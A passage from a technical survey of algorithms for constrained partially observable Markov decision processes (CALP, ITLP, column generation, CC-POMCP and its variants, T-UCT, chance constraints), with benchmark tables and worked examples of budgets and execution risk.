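CALP builds B̂ iteratively. It starts with the corner beliefs and b₀, solves the program, and finds the beliefs that the current controller can reach in one step. It adds the ones farthest from B̂ and repeats until the program's value and the controller's exact reward differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Poupart and colleagues give an informal proof that this process ends with a nearly optimal policy. The stopping test compares only rewards, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the controller meets the budget.

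### CALP against point-based value iteration

Poupart and colleagues compared CALP with CPBVI on nine problems, giving each solver about 1,000 seconds. Of the four problems below, qcd is a quickest-change-detection problem and ncity is the telephone ticketing system. The other two are standard POMDP benchmarks that they modified by adding a cost of 1 for every state-action pair with a low reward.

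| Problem (states; budget) | CPBVI: time / cost / reward | CALP: time / cost / reward | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| qcd (3; 0.2) | 1,002 s / 0.203 / −0.402 | 2.1 s / 0.200 / −0.427 | −0.427 |
| ncity (1,945; 0.2) | 1,263 s / 0.198 / −2.81 | 1,123 s / 0.200 / −2.51 | −2.51 |
| iff (104; 4) | 1,000 s / 4.01 / −5.03 | 959 s / 3.99 / 2.87 | 9.93 |
| tiger-grid (36; 18) | 1,003 s / no feasible policy | 1,019 s / 17.8 / 0.000 | 2.49 |

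On qcd and ncity, CALP's reward equals the upper bound, so its policies are optimal to the precision shown. CPBVI's reward on qcd is slightly higher, but the difference is within its simulation error of 0.032. On five of the nine problems, including tiger-grid, CPBVI found no policy that met the budget, because it could not plan far enough ahead in the time allowed.

The upper bounds also show how much reward CALP may have missed. On iff, the best policy could earn anywhere from 2.87 to 9.93. All of CALP's costs are within budget, but these are the costs after any necessary binary search, so the table doesn't show how often the program initially exceeded the budget.

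### Overshooting without the repair

Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022) later compared CALP with their own method, iterative transition-based linear programming (ITLP), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*. To measure the overshoot, they left out the binary search and kept infeasible policies in the results.

ITLP uses the same kind of occupancy program but chooses the interpolation weights differently. Every interpolation overestimates the value of a belief in an ordinary POMDP, so ITLP looks for the weights that give the lowest estimate. It runs value iteration on the problem without a budget until the values converge, then keeps the final weights. This chooses the weights by reward alone, which may be one reason the method exceeds the budget.

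The infinite-horizon test covered six problems with three budgets each. ITLP exceeded 11 of the 18 budgets and CALP exceeded 9, counting only the 200-belief runs for the one problem tested at several sizes. Many of the excesses were small. With the tightest budgets, however, ITLP went over by 28 percent on the tiger problem and by 27 percent on a parts-painting problem, where CALP went over by less than 1 percent. On a problem about choosing which products to show a website visitor, CALP went over by 20 percent and ITLP by 4 percent.

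The tiger result also shows how misleading the reward of an infeasible policy can be. The program predicted a reward of −292 because the budget allowed so little listening. That prediction should have been an upper bound, but the policy earned −39 in simulation because it listened more than the budget allowed.

Staying within budget also did not guarantee a good policy. In a small maze, CALP met all three budgets but earned about −0.14 each time, while ITLP earned between 0.68 and 1.14 and went over budget once, by about 2 percent.

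Adding beliefs did not reliably keep policies within budget. On a server-query problem, a larger set narrowed the range of budgets that ITLP exceeded, but slightly widened it for CALP. CALP's excess over the medium budget rose from 4.7 percent with 50 beliefs to 6.0 percent with 500. Helmeczi and colleagues spread these beliefs over the whole belief space in advance, whereas the original CALP adds beliefs that its current policy can reach. On the largest problem, which had 129 states, ITLP took 4,609 seconds to compute the transition probabilities, compared with 104 for CALP.

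A designer can easily add further requirements to a linear program. A doctor, for instance, generally may not choose a treatment at random, so Helmeczi and colleagues added yes-or-no variables that force the policy to pick one action at each belief. Over a fixed number of steps, this made little difference to the reward in four of the six problems, but it made the program much harder to solve. On the tiger problem, the solver reached its 1,000-second limit for 23 of 100 budgets. Over an infinite horizon, the extra computing time was negligible, but many of the deterministic policies had substantially lower rewards.

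### Mixing whole policies instead

Walraven and Spaan avoid interpolated costs altogether. Their linear program, described earlier, chooses a probability for each complete policy. Listing every policy is impossible, so they use column generation, a technique that Yost and Washburn had applied to constrained POMDPs in 2000. It starts with very few policies and adds another only when it could improve the mixture:

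1. Begin with the policy that has the lowest expected cost.
2. Solve the linear program over the policies found so far, and read off the multiplier λ for the budget.
3. Solve an ordinary POMDP with reward R − λC.
4. Compute the expected reward V_R and expected cost V_C of the resulting policy, and add it to the program as a new column.
5. Repeat from step 2 until λ stops changing.

The procedure solves the wait-or-act problem in two rounds. It starts with the lowest-cost policy, "never act", which has cost 0 and reward 0. This policy leaves the budget unused, so λ = 0, and solving the ordinary POMDP gives "act now", with cost 1 and reward 1. The linear program then mixes the two policies with probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, for a reward of 0.95, and λ rises to 1. With λ = 1, no policy's reward exceeds its cost, so no new column can improve the mixture and the procedure stops.

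Each round also gives an upper bound on the optimum, namely λĉ plus the highest value of V_R − λV_C. Walraven and Spaan prove that the procedure reaches an optimal solution if the horizon is finite and it solves each ordinary POMDP exactly. This holds because a finite-horizon problem has only finitely many distinct columns, and any policy that can improve the mixture is not yet in the program.

The practical version, CGCP, replaces the exact solver with an approximate one that runs for a limited time. It converts the output into a policy graph, whose nodes hold actions and whose links depend on observations. The conversion may lose some reward, but CGCP can then calculate the graph's expected reward and cost exactly. If the approximate solver misses the best policy, the mixture may get less reward than possible, but the linear program still uses correct costs.

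Helmeczi and colleagues list column generation among the methods that do not guarantee feasibility, which seems too harsh for the finite-horizon version. If the first policy is within budget, every mixture the linear program can select is too, even if the procedure stops early.

Walraven and Spaan tested CGCP against a finite-horizon version of CALP on robot navigation, with ten time steps, a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal, and a limit on the expected number of moves. Both found optimal policies on the two smallest mazes. On a larger maze with a limit of two moves, CGCP took 301 seconds to find a policy that earned 118.66, within 0.04 of its upper bound, while CALP took 624 seconds to find one that earned 64.58. On the hardest maze, with a limit of four moves, CGCP's policy earned 240 and CALP's earned 89, although CGCP's may have been as much as 102 below the optimum.

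In a maintenance problem with two bridges and an expected-cost limit of 667, CGCP's policy had an expected cost equal to the limit, but the actual cost had a standard deviation of 119 across a million simulated runs.

### Offline solvers of 2025 and 2026

Recent offline solvers have made progress mainly on problems without a budget, and the two described here put no limit on expected cost. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) uses simulation to compute a complete policy in advance and is meant for problems too large for earlier offline methods. *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (2025) covers problems in which actions and observations involve no chance and only the starting state is uncertain. On one route-finding problem, its solver reached a 100 percent success rate within 11 seconds, using a controller with 11 nodes. Two competing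 methods took 14 and 24 seconds to reach a high success rate and needed more than 140 nodes.

Ordinary POMDP solvers can still help with budgeted problems. Subtracting the cost, scaled by a multiplier, from the reward turns a constrained POMDP into a series of unconstrained ones. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained* (2023) uses this method for robot tasks with logical specifications, solving each unconstrained POMDP with any off-the-shelf solver and adjusting the multiplier as it goes.

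Zaccaria and colleagues did much the same in October 2026 when they needed a benchmark for their own learning method. They ran SARSOP, a 2008 solver for ordinary POMDPs, on a grid with 49 states. They tried λ = 0, then 1, 2, 4 and so on until a policy met the budget, then narrowed the interval with up to 12 bisection steps. They mixed a feasible policy with an infeasible one by drawing one of the two at the start of each run. This is close to column generation, except that they estimated costs by simulation, so they had to leave a statistical margin below the budget.

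That mixture earned the reward of 3.426 reported earlier. An agent that could see the true state would have earned 4.162 under the same budget, so hidden information reduced the reward by about 18 percent. Even on this small grid, Zaccaria and colleagues allowed SARSOP up to 20 minutes for each value of λ. For much larger problems, Helmeczi and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo tree search, which the online planner CC-POMCP uses to look ahead only from the agent's current belief.

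## Searching for budgeted policies while acting

An online planner chooses only the agent's next action, then plans again after the agent acts and receives an observation. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP (cost-constrained partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which plans online under a budget on expected cost. Earlier methods, including Undurti and How's 2010 online search, needed an explicit model of the environment. CC-POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a sampled next state, observation, reward and cost.

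CC-POMCP extends POMCP, Silver and Veness's 2010 planner for POMDPs without constraints. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues added a budget to POMCP in the obvious way, by blocking any action whose estimated cost exceeded ĉ. The baseline did badly because its first simulations followed poor policies, so their costs usually exceeded the budget whichever action they started with. When every action was blocked, it chose at random.

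### Adjusting the price of cost

CC-POMCP instead puts a price on cost, by working on the dual of the occupancy program. If V*(λ) is the best value of the ordinary POMDP with reward R − λC from the starting belief, the dual problem is to choose the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes

V*(λ) + λĉ

This function is convex and made of straight pieces. Lee and colleagues prove that λ can move toward the minimum by following the gap between cost and budget:

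λ ← λ + αₙ (V_C(b₀) − ĉ)

Here V_C(b₀) is the expected cost of the policy that is best at the current λ, and αₙ is a step size that shrinks over time. The weight on cost, λ, rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under budget.

In the wait-or-act problem with ĉ = 0.95, the best policy for any λ below 1 is to act immediately, at a cost of 1. The gap is 0.05, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, the best policy is never to act, so the gap is −0.95 and λ falls. λ therefore rises much more slowly than it falls. With step sizes of 1/n, it would need about 270 million updates to get from 0 to 1. Larger steps solve that problem, but their size has to be chosen by hand.

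CC-POMCP also caps λ at (R_max − R_min) / (τ(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards and τ is an amount by which some policy can go below the budget. The submitted version of *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* based the cap on R_max alone. A conference reviewer pointed out that this is valid only if rewards are never negative, and the published version uses the difference. Neither formula gives a cap when the budget ĉ is the lowest achievable cost, because then no policy can go below it.

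### One simulation at a time

Solving a POMDP exactly for each value of λ would take far too long, so CC-POMCP runs one simulation, adjusts λ slightly, and repeats until its time is up. It stores the results in a tree whose nodes are histories, with the agent's current history h₀ at the root. For each action at each node, it keeps a visit count N(h,a), an average discounted reward Q_R(h,a) and an average discounted cost Q_C(h,a).

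*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) divides each round of a Monte Carlo tree search into selection, expansion, simulation and backup. In CC-POMCP, a round goes as follows:

1. Draw a hidden state from the current belief, which the planner stores as a collection of sampled states called particles.
2. Go down the tree. At each node, take the action with the highest value of Q_R(h,a) − λQ_C(h,a) + κ√(log N(h) / N(h,a)), run the simulator, and follow the branch for the observation it returns. The last term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and κ sets its size.
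3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and simulate the rest of the run with a simple default policy, up to a maximum depth.
4. Go back up to the root, updating the two averages at each node along the way.
5. Pick the best root action a, this time without the bonus, and update the multiplier: λ ← λ + αₙ (Q_C(h₀,a) − ĉ).

Because the reward and cost averages are separate, the planner can recombine them whenever λ changes without discarding earlier simulations. But the planner chose the actions in those simulations using earlier values of λ, so the averages lag behind the current one.

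The search also updates the belief. It stores each simulated state at the node where it occurred, and after the agent takes a real action and receives an observation, the states stored at the node for that action and observation become the new set of particles.

### Mixing near-tied actions

At the right λ, CC-POMCP may have to randomize between two tied actions, one over budget and one under it. Because its value estimates are noisy, it treats actions as tied if their combined values differ by less than a tolerance, which shrinks as the visit counts grow.

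A small linear program then chooses the probabilities that bring the mixture's expected cost as close as possible to ĉ. With one budget, no solver is needed. If the two actions have costs c₁ < ĉ < c₂, the agent takes the higher-cost action with probability (ĉ − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁). In the wait-or-act problem, this formula gives a probability of 0.95 for acting immediately, and CC-POMCP converged to this optimal mixture in Lee and colleagues' test.

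The linear program allows a gap between the mixture's cost and the budget but penalizes it, so the planner can always return an action, even when every near-tied action is over budget.

### Resetting the budget after each step

After the agent acts, the next search needs a budget of its own. Lee and colleagues argue that it should be the cost that the plan already expected on the branch the agent has reached:

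ĉₜ₊₁ = V_C(bₜ₊₁)

Suppose the rover in the cave plans to enter tunnel A whatever its sensor reading, at an expected cost of 5. The expected cost is 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. If the reading is bad, the budget rises from 5 to 8, so entering A is exactly within the budget. The search that follows does not rule out A, because the original plan already allowed for the higher cost in this branch. If the reading is good, the budget falls to 2, which keeps the average at 5.

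This rule assumes that the search has found the exact expected cost of the optimal plan, which would take infinitely many simulations. Lee and colleagues' pseudocode uses a different formula:

ĉ ← ( ĉ − π(a|h) c̄(h,a) − Σ π(a′|h) Q_C(h,a′) ) / ( γ π(a|h) )

Here a is the action the agent drew, c̄(h,a) is that action's average immediate cost, and the sum runs over the actions it might have drawn instead. The formula correctly accounts for the agent's own randomization. In the wait-or-act problem, for example, an agent that draws "wait" gets a new budget of (0.95 − 0.95 × 1) / (0.9 × 0.05) = 0, so it can never act later.

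The formula for the new budget, however, does not include the observation. If the agent chooses its action without randomizing, the formula reduces to (ĉ − c̄)/γ, so the new budget is the same after every observation. The rover would again keep its budget of 5 after a bad reading and turn away from A.

The omission can also lead to violations of the ordinary constraint. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) gives an example in which the agent sees the state and has a budget of 0.5. Its action leads with equal probability to a good state or a bad one, and in the bad state it always incurs a cost of 1. To keep the expected cost at 0.5, it must therefore incur no cost in the good state. CC-POMCP carries the budget of 0.5 into both states and uses all of it in the good state to earn more reward, so its expected cost is 0.75.

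A correct update would give the agent a budget of 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good one. An expected-cost constraint requires raising the budget after bad news and making a matching cut after good news, even though the increase looks perverse. A designer who wants bad news to count against the agent needs a different constraint, such as the recursive one.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for a version of CC-POMCP that runs t simulations at a fixed λ, discards the tree after each update of λ, and increases t over time. They assume that the error in the estimated cost shrinks at least as fast as M log t / t for some constant M. This is the usual rate for UCT, the tree-search method POMCP is based on. As t goes to infinity, with probability one, either the estimated cost is on the same side of the budget ĉ as the policy's true expected cost,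 so that λ moves in the right direction, or the true expected cost is already within M log t / t of ĉ.

The result is asymptotic and concerns the multiplier, so it doesn't bound how far the agent's policy may exceed the budget after a finite search. It also doesn't quite describe the algorithm in the pseudocode, which updates λ after every simulation and keeps the tree.

One conference reviewer considered this the work's main weakness. With limited time, POMCP finds only an approximate policy, so nothing ensures that the agent stays within budget, and the reviewer concluded that the method was "not useful for domains that must be modeled as a CPOMDP". That verdict seems too harsh for a ticketing system, where a small overshoot is tolerable, but it is fair for the reviewer's example, a drone that must not run out of battery. Zaccaria and colleagues give finite-time guarantees, but for a learning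 method.

### Rocksample and Pong

The largest tests with hidden state used Rocksample(n, k), in which a rover on an n × n grid has to find out which of k rocks are good, collect those, and leave the map. The problem has roughly n² × 2ᵏ states, because each rock may be good or bad. Lee and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to every use of the rock sensor and to every action with a negative reward, and set the budget at 1. They gave CALP ten minutes per problem.

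| Problem | States | CALP: cost | Baseline: cost | CC-POMCP: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocksample(5, 7) | 3,201 | 0.78 | 12.74 | 0.79 |
| Rocksample(7, 8) | 12,544 | 1.20 | 13.92 | 0.56 |
| Rocksample(11, 11) | 247,808 | no result | 15.29 | 0.09 |
| Rocksample(15, 15) | 7,372,800 | no result | 16.27 | 0.69 |

On the smallest problem, CC-POMCP earned a reward comparable to CALP's when it had more than two seconds to search. On the next problem, CC-POMCP earned more reward than CALP, whose controller exceeded the budget. On the two largest problems, CC-POMCP kept costs within the budget after a few seconds of searching.

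The planner's cost of 0.09 on Rocksample(11, 11) left nine tenths of its budget unused. This is not necessarily a good sign, because a better policy might have used the sensor more. Another reviewer noted that Rocksample is easier than its state counts suggest. Learning about one rock gives no information about the others, so the problem is more like a collection of small POMDPs joined by a route-planning task.

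The Pong experiment had no hidden state, because the planner could read all 1,024 bits of the game's memory. To keep the agent's paddle near the center, Lee and colleagues set the cost per step at 0 in the middle fifth of the screen, 1 in the zones on either side of it, and 2 in the zones at the edges. The highest possible discounted cost was 200, so a budget of 200 imposed no constraint.

| Budget | CC-POMCP: discounted cost | Average score (agent–opponent) |
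|---|---|---|
| 200 | 133.00 | 21.0–0.0 |
| 100 | 99.88 | 20.7–1.4 |
| 50 | 49.95 | 20.7–2.8 |
| 30 | 30.40 | 13.2–13.2 |
| 20 | 25.36 | 2.2–20.1 |

With budgets of 50 or more, the agent's cost was almost exactly the amount allowed, and it still won easily. At a budget of 20, its cost was 27 percent over, well outside the reported margin of 1.25. It also lost nearly every rally, so it was not trading the extra cost for points. A paddle that stayed in the middle would incur almost no cost, so a feasible policy should exist, but the search did not find one. Lee and colleagues write that CC-POMCP was "generally respecting the cost constraint", which is true of the other four budgets, within sampling error.

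### Continuous actions and observations

CC-POMCP needs to visit the same node many times, but when observations are continuous, every simulation produces a new observation and the tree never gets deeper than a single step. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) handles this with progressive widening. A node with N visits may get a new child only while it has at most kNᵅ children, where k and α are constants. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a node has about ten children after 100 visits, and further simulations have to reuse them until the limit rises.

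Widening causes a problem of its own. Each new observation node contains only the one state that produced it, so below that node the search proceeds as if the agent knew the state. Jamgochian and colleagues built three planners, all of which update λ as CC-POMCP does:

- CPOMCP-DPW adds widening and leaves the problem in place.
- CPOMCPOW adds further simulated states to each observation node and weights each one by the probability that it would produce the observation.
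- CPFT-DPW searches over whole beliefs, each approximated by a set of particles.

They also found that the ordinary cost averages were too pessimistic. In their LightDark problem, an agent on a line starts near position 2, unsure of its position. It must stop near 0, and it can find out where it is by first moving toward a light at 10. There is a cliff beyond 12, where each step incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1. Moving 5 units toward the light is safe because the agent can always turn back. But CPOMCPOW estimated the expected cost of this move at 0.32, because the average included simulations that went on to try dangerous moves.

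Jamgochian and colleagues therefore added an option to propagate the cost of the lowest-cost action at each node up the tree. The estimated cost of the 5-unit move fell to 0.00, and the move's share of the search rose from 19 to 33 percent. However, the option can make cost estimates too low, because it combines the reward from the actions the search tried with the cost of the lowest-cost one, and there may be no single action that offers both.

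| Planner | LightDark (0.1): reward / cost | Van der Pol Tag (2.5): reward / cost | Spillpoint (0): reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 17.1 / 0.090 | 24.5 / 1.57 | 3.93 / 0.001 |
| CPFT-DPW | 51.9 / 0.044 | −0.6 / 1.05 | 4.19 / 0.001 |
| CPOMCP-DPW | −6.5 / 0.000 | 12.5 / 1.71 | 3.17 / 0.001 |

The budgets are in parentheses. In Van der Pol Tag, the agent chases a moving target and has a limited budget for good observations. Spillpoint models underground carbon dioxide storage, with a budget that permits no leaks. The best planner differed from problem to problem. CPOMCP-DPW did poorly on LightDark, probably because going to the light has little value in a search that treats the state as known.

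All average costs are within budget except on Spillpoint, where small leaks occurred. Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge that their planners, like CC-POMCP, satisfy the constraint only in the limit. They add that widening makes this worse because the search may never sample a high-cost part of the tree.

### A separate multiplier for each history

CC-POMCP uses one λ for the whole tree, although different histories may require different degrees of caution. Stocco and colleagues describe a problem in which the best feasible plan requires one λ at the first step and another at the second. If the search uses a single high λ, it explores a cautious plan with little reward, and if it uses a single low λ, it explores the plan with the most reward, which exceeds the budget. In both cases it misses the best feasible plan.

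Their modification, called CC-POMCP+ or CPOMCPOW+ depending on which planner it changes, stores a multiplier λ(h) at every node, initialized to the parent's value. Each simulation also carries a remaining budget down the tree, updating it with the same recursion as in the recursive constraint. On the way back up, the planner raises λ(h) at nodes where the estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget and lowers it where the estimated cost is below that budget.

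On a tiger problem with a budget of 0.9, CC-POMCP's single multiplier settled at a low value, and the agent opened a door immediately. With separate multipliers, the one at the root settled at a higher value than those below it, so the agent listened before opening a door. The share of runs that exceeded the budget fell from 59 to 27 percent.

The average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. Both planners stayed within the budget on average, with costs of 0.66 and 0.30, so the original planner did better by the standard of an ordinary CPOMDP. Stocco and colleagues prefer the safer result because they also count violations in individual runs. They also note that the method could plan online for the recursive constraint.

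On LightDark, separate multipliers cut violations from 10 to 2 percent of runs and the average cost from 0.092 to 0.017. The reward fell from 30.3 to 28.0, well within the standard error of about 7.5. The new planner picked the safe 5-unit first move in 82 percent of trials, up from 65 percent with the original. On Spillpoint, separate multipliers made no real difference. Leaks occurred in eight of ten runs with the original planner and nine of ten with the new one. The budget there is zero, so a uniformly high multiplier is enough to guide the search.

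The modified planners have no stronger guarantee than the originals. Stocco and colleagues warn that these planners may converge more slowly, because each node has to learn its own multiplier, and that they don't guarantee safety if the search stops early.

### Storing the whole trade-off

Kurečka and colleagues' planner, T-UCT (AAAI 2025), drops the multiplier and works on fully observed problems. At each node, it estimates a Pareto curve, which gives the highest expected reward achievable at each level of expected cost. To choose an action, it finds the corners of the curve just below and just above the current budget and mixes the corresponding actions so that the expected cost equals the budget.

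The planner also uses the curves to set its next budget. Each possible outcome of an action has its own curve, and the planner picks a point on each so that the costs average out to the remaining budget. After the action, it continues from the point chosen for the outcome that occurred, and the cost at that point becomes its new budget. This is the correction needed in the example with the good and bad states.

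Kurečka and colleagues prove that if a feasible policy exists, then for any ε > 0 there is a number of simulations per step at which T-UCT's expected cost is at most ĉ + ε. Like the theorem for CC-POMCP, this one is asymptotic, because it doesn't specify how many simulations are needed. But it bounds the expected cost of the policy the agent actually follows, including its budget updates.

The experiments compared T-UCT with CC-POMCP and with RAMCP, a 2018 planner that ignores cost during the search and then imposes the budget by solving a linear program over the finished tree. Each configuration was run 300 times. On small grids with traps that could end the run, at the longest time limit, T-UCT kept the average cost within budget in 78 percent of configurations, RAMCP in 69 percent and CC-POMCP in 59 percent.

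On a simulated map of Manhattan, where an agent accepts maintenance jobs and is penalized for arriving late, CC-POMCP met the budget in 94 percent of configurations, compared with 75 percent for T-UCT and 25 percent for RAMCP. But it did so by refusing almost every job, and T-UCT earned up to ten times as much. After allowing for sampling error, neither CC-POMCP nor T-UCT exceeded the budget by more than 0.05 in any configuration. Kurečka and colleagues attribute CC-POMCP's weak results to its budget update and to how slowly λ converges.

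Computing its curves slows T-UCT down. On the large grids, it completed about 1,000 simulations per step, compared with 2,600 for CC-POMCP. With hidden states, the curves would have to cover histories of observations, and Kurečka and colleagues did not test that case.

### Other recent planners

CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW are still standard comparisons. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses both as its state-of-the-art baselines for constrained POMDPs. Its task is to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe region, so the experiments required expressing this task as a reward and a cost, based on the distances to the goal and to the unsafe region.

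*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* replaces the expected immediate cost in the search with its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes. Its experiments apply this change to POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, the unconstrained planners that Jamgochian and colleagues extended. In a continuous laser-tag game, the danger zones give random rewards that average zero, so a planner that uses expected values can't distinguish them from safe ground. There, the CVaR version of POMCPOW reduced the tail-risk measure of accumulated cost by 97 percent. The new versions also did better than the originals in the other three environments.

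A budget-based search can return an over-budget action if it stops too soon, because dangerous actions stay in the tree and the multiplier only makes them less attractive. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) removes dangerous actions from the tree, so its planner can return the best safe action found so far whenever it stops. The planner judges safety only from the part of the tree it has already expanded, so it can still miss a danger it has not yet sampled. It also replaces the budget on average cost with a constraint on probability.

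## Chance constraints on the probability of a violation

A chance constraint requires that the probability of any violation in the failure set F be at most Δ. Santana and colleagues, who derived the calculation for hidden states in 2016, call this probability the execution risk. From a belief b, under a policy π, it is

er(b,π) = Pr[ (s,a) ∈ F at some step from now on | b, π ]

and the constraint is er(b₀,π) ≤ Δ.

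A chance constraint weights late violations the same as early ones, unlike a discounted budget. It also does not depend on how severe the violations are or how many occur. An agent that survives its first violation can commit ten more without raising the execution risk.

### The recursion

A run that fails either fails at the present step or gets through it and fails later. If the policy takes action a, the probability of failing now, r(b,a), is the belief's total weight on the states where a is a failure. The probability of failing later has to come from a belief that takes the agent's safety so far into account. The calculation therefore goes as follows:

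1. Set the belief to zero on every state where a is a failure, and divide the rest by 1 − r(b,a) so that it adds up to 1. Call the result b_safe.
2. For each observation o, apply the ordinary belief update to b_safe. This gives a new belief b̃ᵃᵒ, as well as the probability of o given that the agent was safe.
3. Compute the execution risk from each new belief in the same way, and combine the results:

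er(b,π) = r(b,a) + (1 − r(b,a)) Σₒ Pr(o | b_safe,a) er(b̃ᵃᵒ,π)

At the last step there is no future, and the risk is just r(b,a).

Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, justify the conditioning by assuming that an agent in a risky state can't act any further, so an agent that is still acting must have been safe. The recursion is correct without this assumption because it adds up the probabilities of the first violation at each step, and nothing that happens after a first violation affects that sum. Khonji and Khalifa (2023), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions*, point out that the model in general doesn't need the assumption.

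### Why the risks are not independent

Suppose the agent in the passage problem must cross the passage and return the same way without inspecting it, and that a failed crossing doesn't end the run. The first crossing has a risk of 0.1. If that crossing is safe, the passage must be clear, so b_safe assigns the hazard probability 0 and the return trip adds no risk. The execution risk is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

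An agent that can't tell whether its first crossing failed still has an ordinary belief of 0.1 that the passage is hazardous. A planner that used this belief for the return trip would calculate a violation probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, as if the hazard were redrawn between the two crossings. Under a bound of Δ = 0.15, it would reject the round trip, although the true probability is 0.1.

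Assuming independence can also lead a planner to underestimate the risk. Suppose that exactly one of two doors is fatal, each with probability 0.5, and the plan uses both. The first door has a risk of 0.5. If it is safe, the second is certainly fatal, so the execution risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Assuming independence gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With Δ = 0.8, a planner that assumes independence would accept a plan that is certain to fail.

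Assuming independence is sometimes correct. Khonji and Khalifa describe a robot that can see its own position on a grid and has to pass a fire at two points. At each point it slips into the fire with probability 0.1. The slips are independent, so the total risk is 0.19. In the passage, however, both crossings depend on the same hidden fact. Persistent hidden facts are a large part of the reason for using a POMDP, so independence is a risky default. Moss and colleagues nevertheless assume it in ConstrainedZero when they combine present and future failure probabilities.

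If an upper bound on the probability of a violation is enough, a designer can use the ordinary beliefs and add up the failure probabilities at each step. This gives 0.2 for the round trip and 1 for the doors. The sum is the expected number of violations, which can't be smaller than the probability of at least one. Limiting the undiscounted expected number of violations to Δ therefore guarantees that the chance constraint holds, though it may rule out some policies that satisfy the constraint.

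### Risk as a cost on histories

Khonji and colleagues turn the chance constraint exactly into an expected-cost constraint. The cost of a history that ends in an action is the probability of getting that far without a violation, multiplied by the probability that the last action then causes one. This product depends only on the history, so a planner can compute it before choosing the rest of the policy. The sum of these products over all the histories in a policy is its execution risk. Any method for constrained POMDPs that allows a separate cost for each history can therefore handle a chance constraint.

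The planner must still compute expected rewards from the ordinary belief. In the round trip, the return crossing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the passage may be hazardous even if the agent hasn't noticed. That crossing adds nothing to the risk, because any run in which it fails has already failed once. Using b_safe for both reward and risk would give an expected reward of 10, whereas using the ordinary belief for both would overstate the risk. An exact planner therefore needs two beliefs for the same history, and the next observation can have a different probability under each.

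### A bound on the chance of a poor total

Some papers apply the probability constraint to the total payoff instead of to bad states. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. One pays 10,000 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 100 with probability 99/100 and otherwise nothing. An agent that maximizes expected payoff picks the first, because its average is 100 rather than 99, even though it pays nothing in 99 runs out of 100.

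Their remedy is to maximize the expected payoff among policies that satisfy

Pr[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) < τ ] ≤ Δ

where τ is the lowest acceptable payoff. With τ = 100 and Δ = 0.01, only the second policy is feasible. An earlier work, *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, had required the payoff to reach the threshold in every run. It called this kind of constraint "execution-based", in contrast to the "state-based" constraint of Santana and colleagues.

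The same run can satisfy a payoff threshold and violate a state-based constraint. An agent that hits a wall has violated a state-based constraint whatever it does afterward, but it can still meet a payoff threshold if later gains make up for early losses. The payoff form is also close to what many people expect a budget to mean, because if the running total counts cost instead of reward, the constraint bounds the probability that a single run overspends.

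Chatterjee and colleagues show how to reduce the payoff constraint to a state-based one. They replace each state s with a triple (s, i, x), where i is the number of steps taken and x is the discounted payoff so far. Taking action a moves the agent to

(s′, i + 1, x + γⁱ R(s,a))

with the same probability that the original model gives to s′. The bad states are the triples at the final step N with x < τ. Entering one of them is the same event as finishing with too low a payoff, so the execution risk in the new model is the probability that the constraint limits.

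For instance, let γ = 0.9, τ = 15 and N = 2, with a possible reward of 10 at each step. An agent that collects both rewards finishes with 10 + 9 = 19. An agent that collects only the first finishes with 10 and enters a bad state, even if it ends in the same place as the agent that collected both.

With an infinite horizon, there is no final step at which to check the total. Discounting makes late rewards small, but even a tiny error can move a payoff from just above τ to just below it. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance η. They choose N large enough that rewards after step N can change the payoff by at most η/2, and compare the total at step N with τ − η/2. The resulting policy has a probability of at most Δ of a payoff below τ − η, and its expected payoff is within η of the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and η = 0.1, their condition requires N to be at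 least 117.

The drawback of the reduction is its size. Khonji and Khalifa use a similar construction to track the total time a robot's actions have taken, and note that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon. Rounding the totals keeps this growth manageable but slightly loosens the threshold.

Chatterjee and colleagues also assume that the agent can work out its rewards from what it observes, so that it always knows its running total. Many benchmarks satisfy this, but the passage problem doesn't, because the reward for crossing is 10 or 0 depending on a state that the agent can't see beforehand. The reduction would still work without this assumption, since x can be hidden, just as s can. The assumption matters for their planner, RAMCP, which they prefer to solving the enlarged model with Santana and colleagues' RAO*.

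### A bound on future beliefs

Another approach looks at what the agent will believe. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, call a belief safe if it gives the safe states a total probability of at least δ. They then require that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every belief the agent passes through up to the planning horizon is safe:

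Pr[ Pr(sₜ is safe | bₜ) ≥ δ for every t | b₀, π ] ≥ 1 − ε

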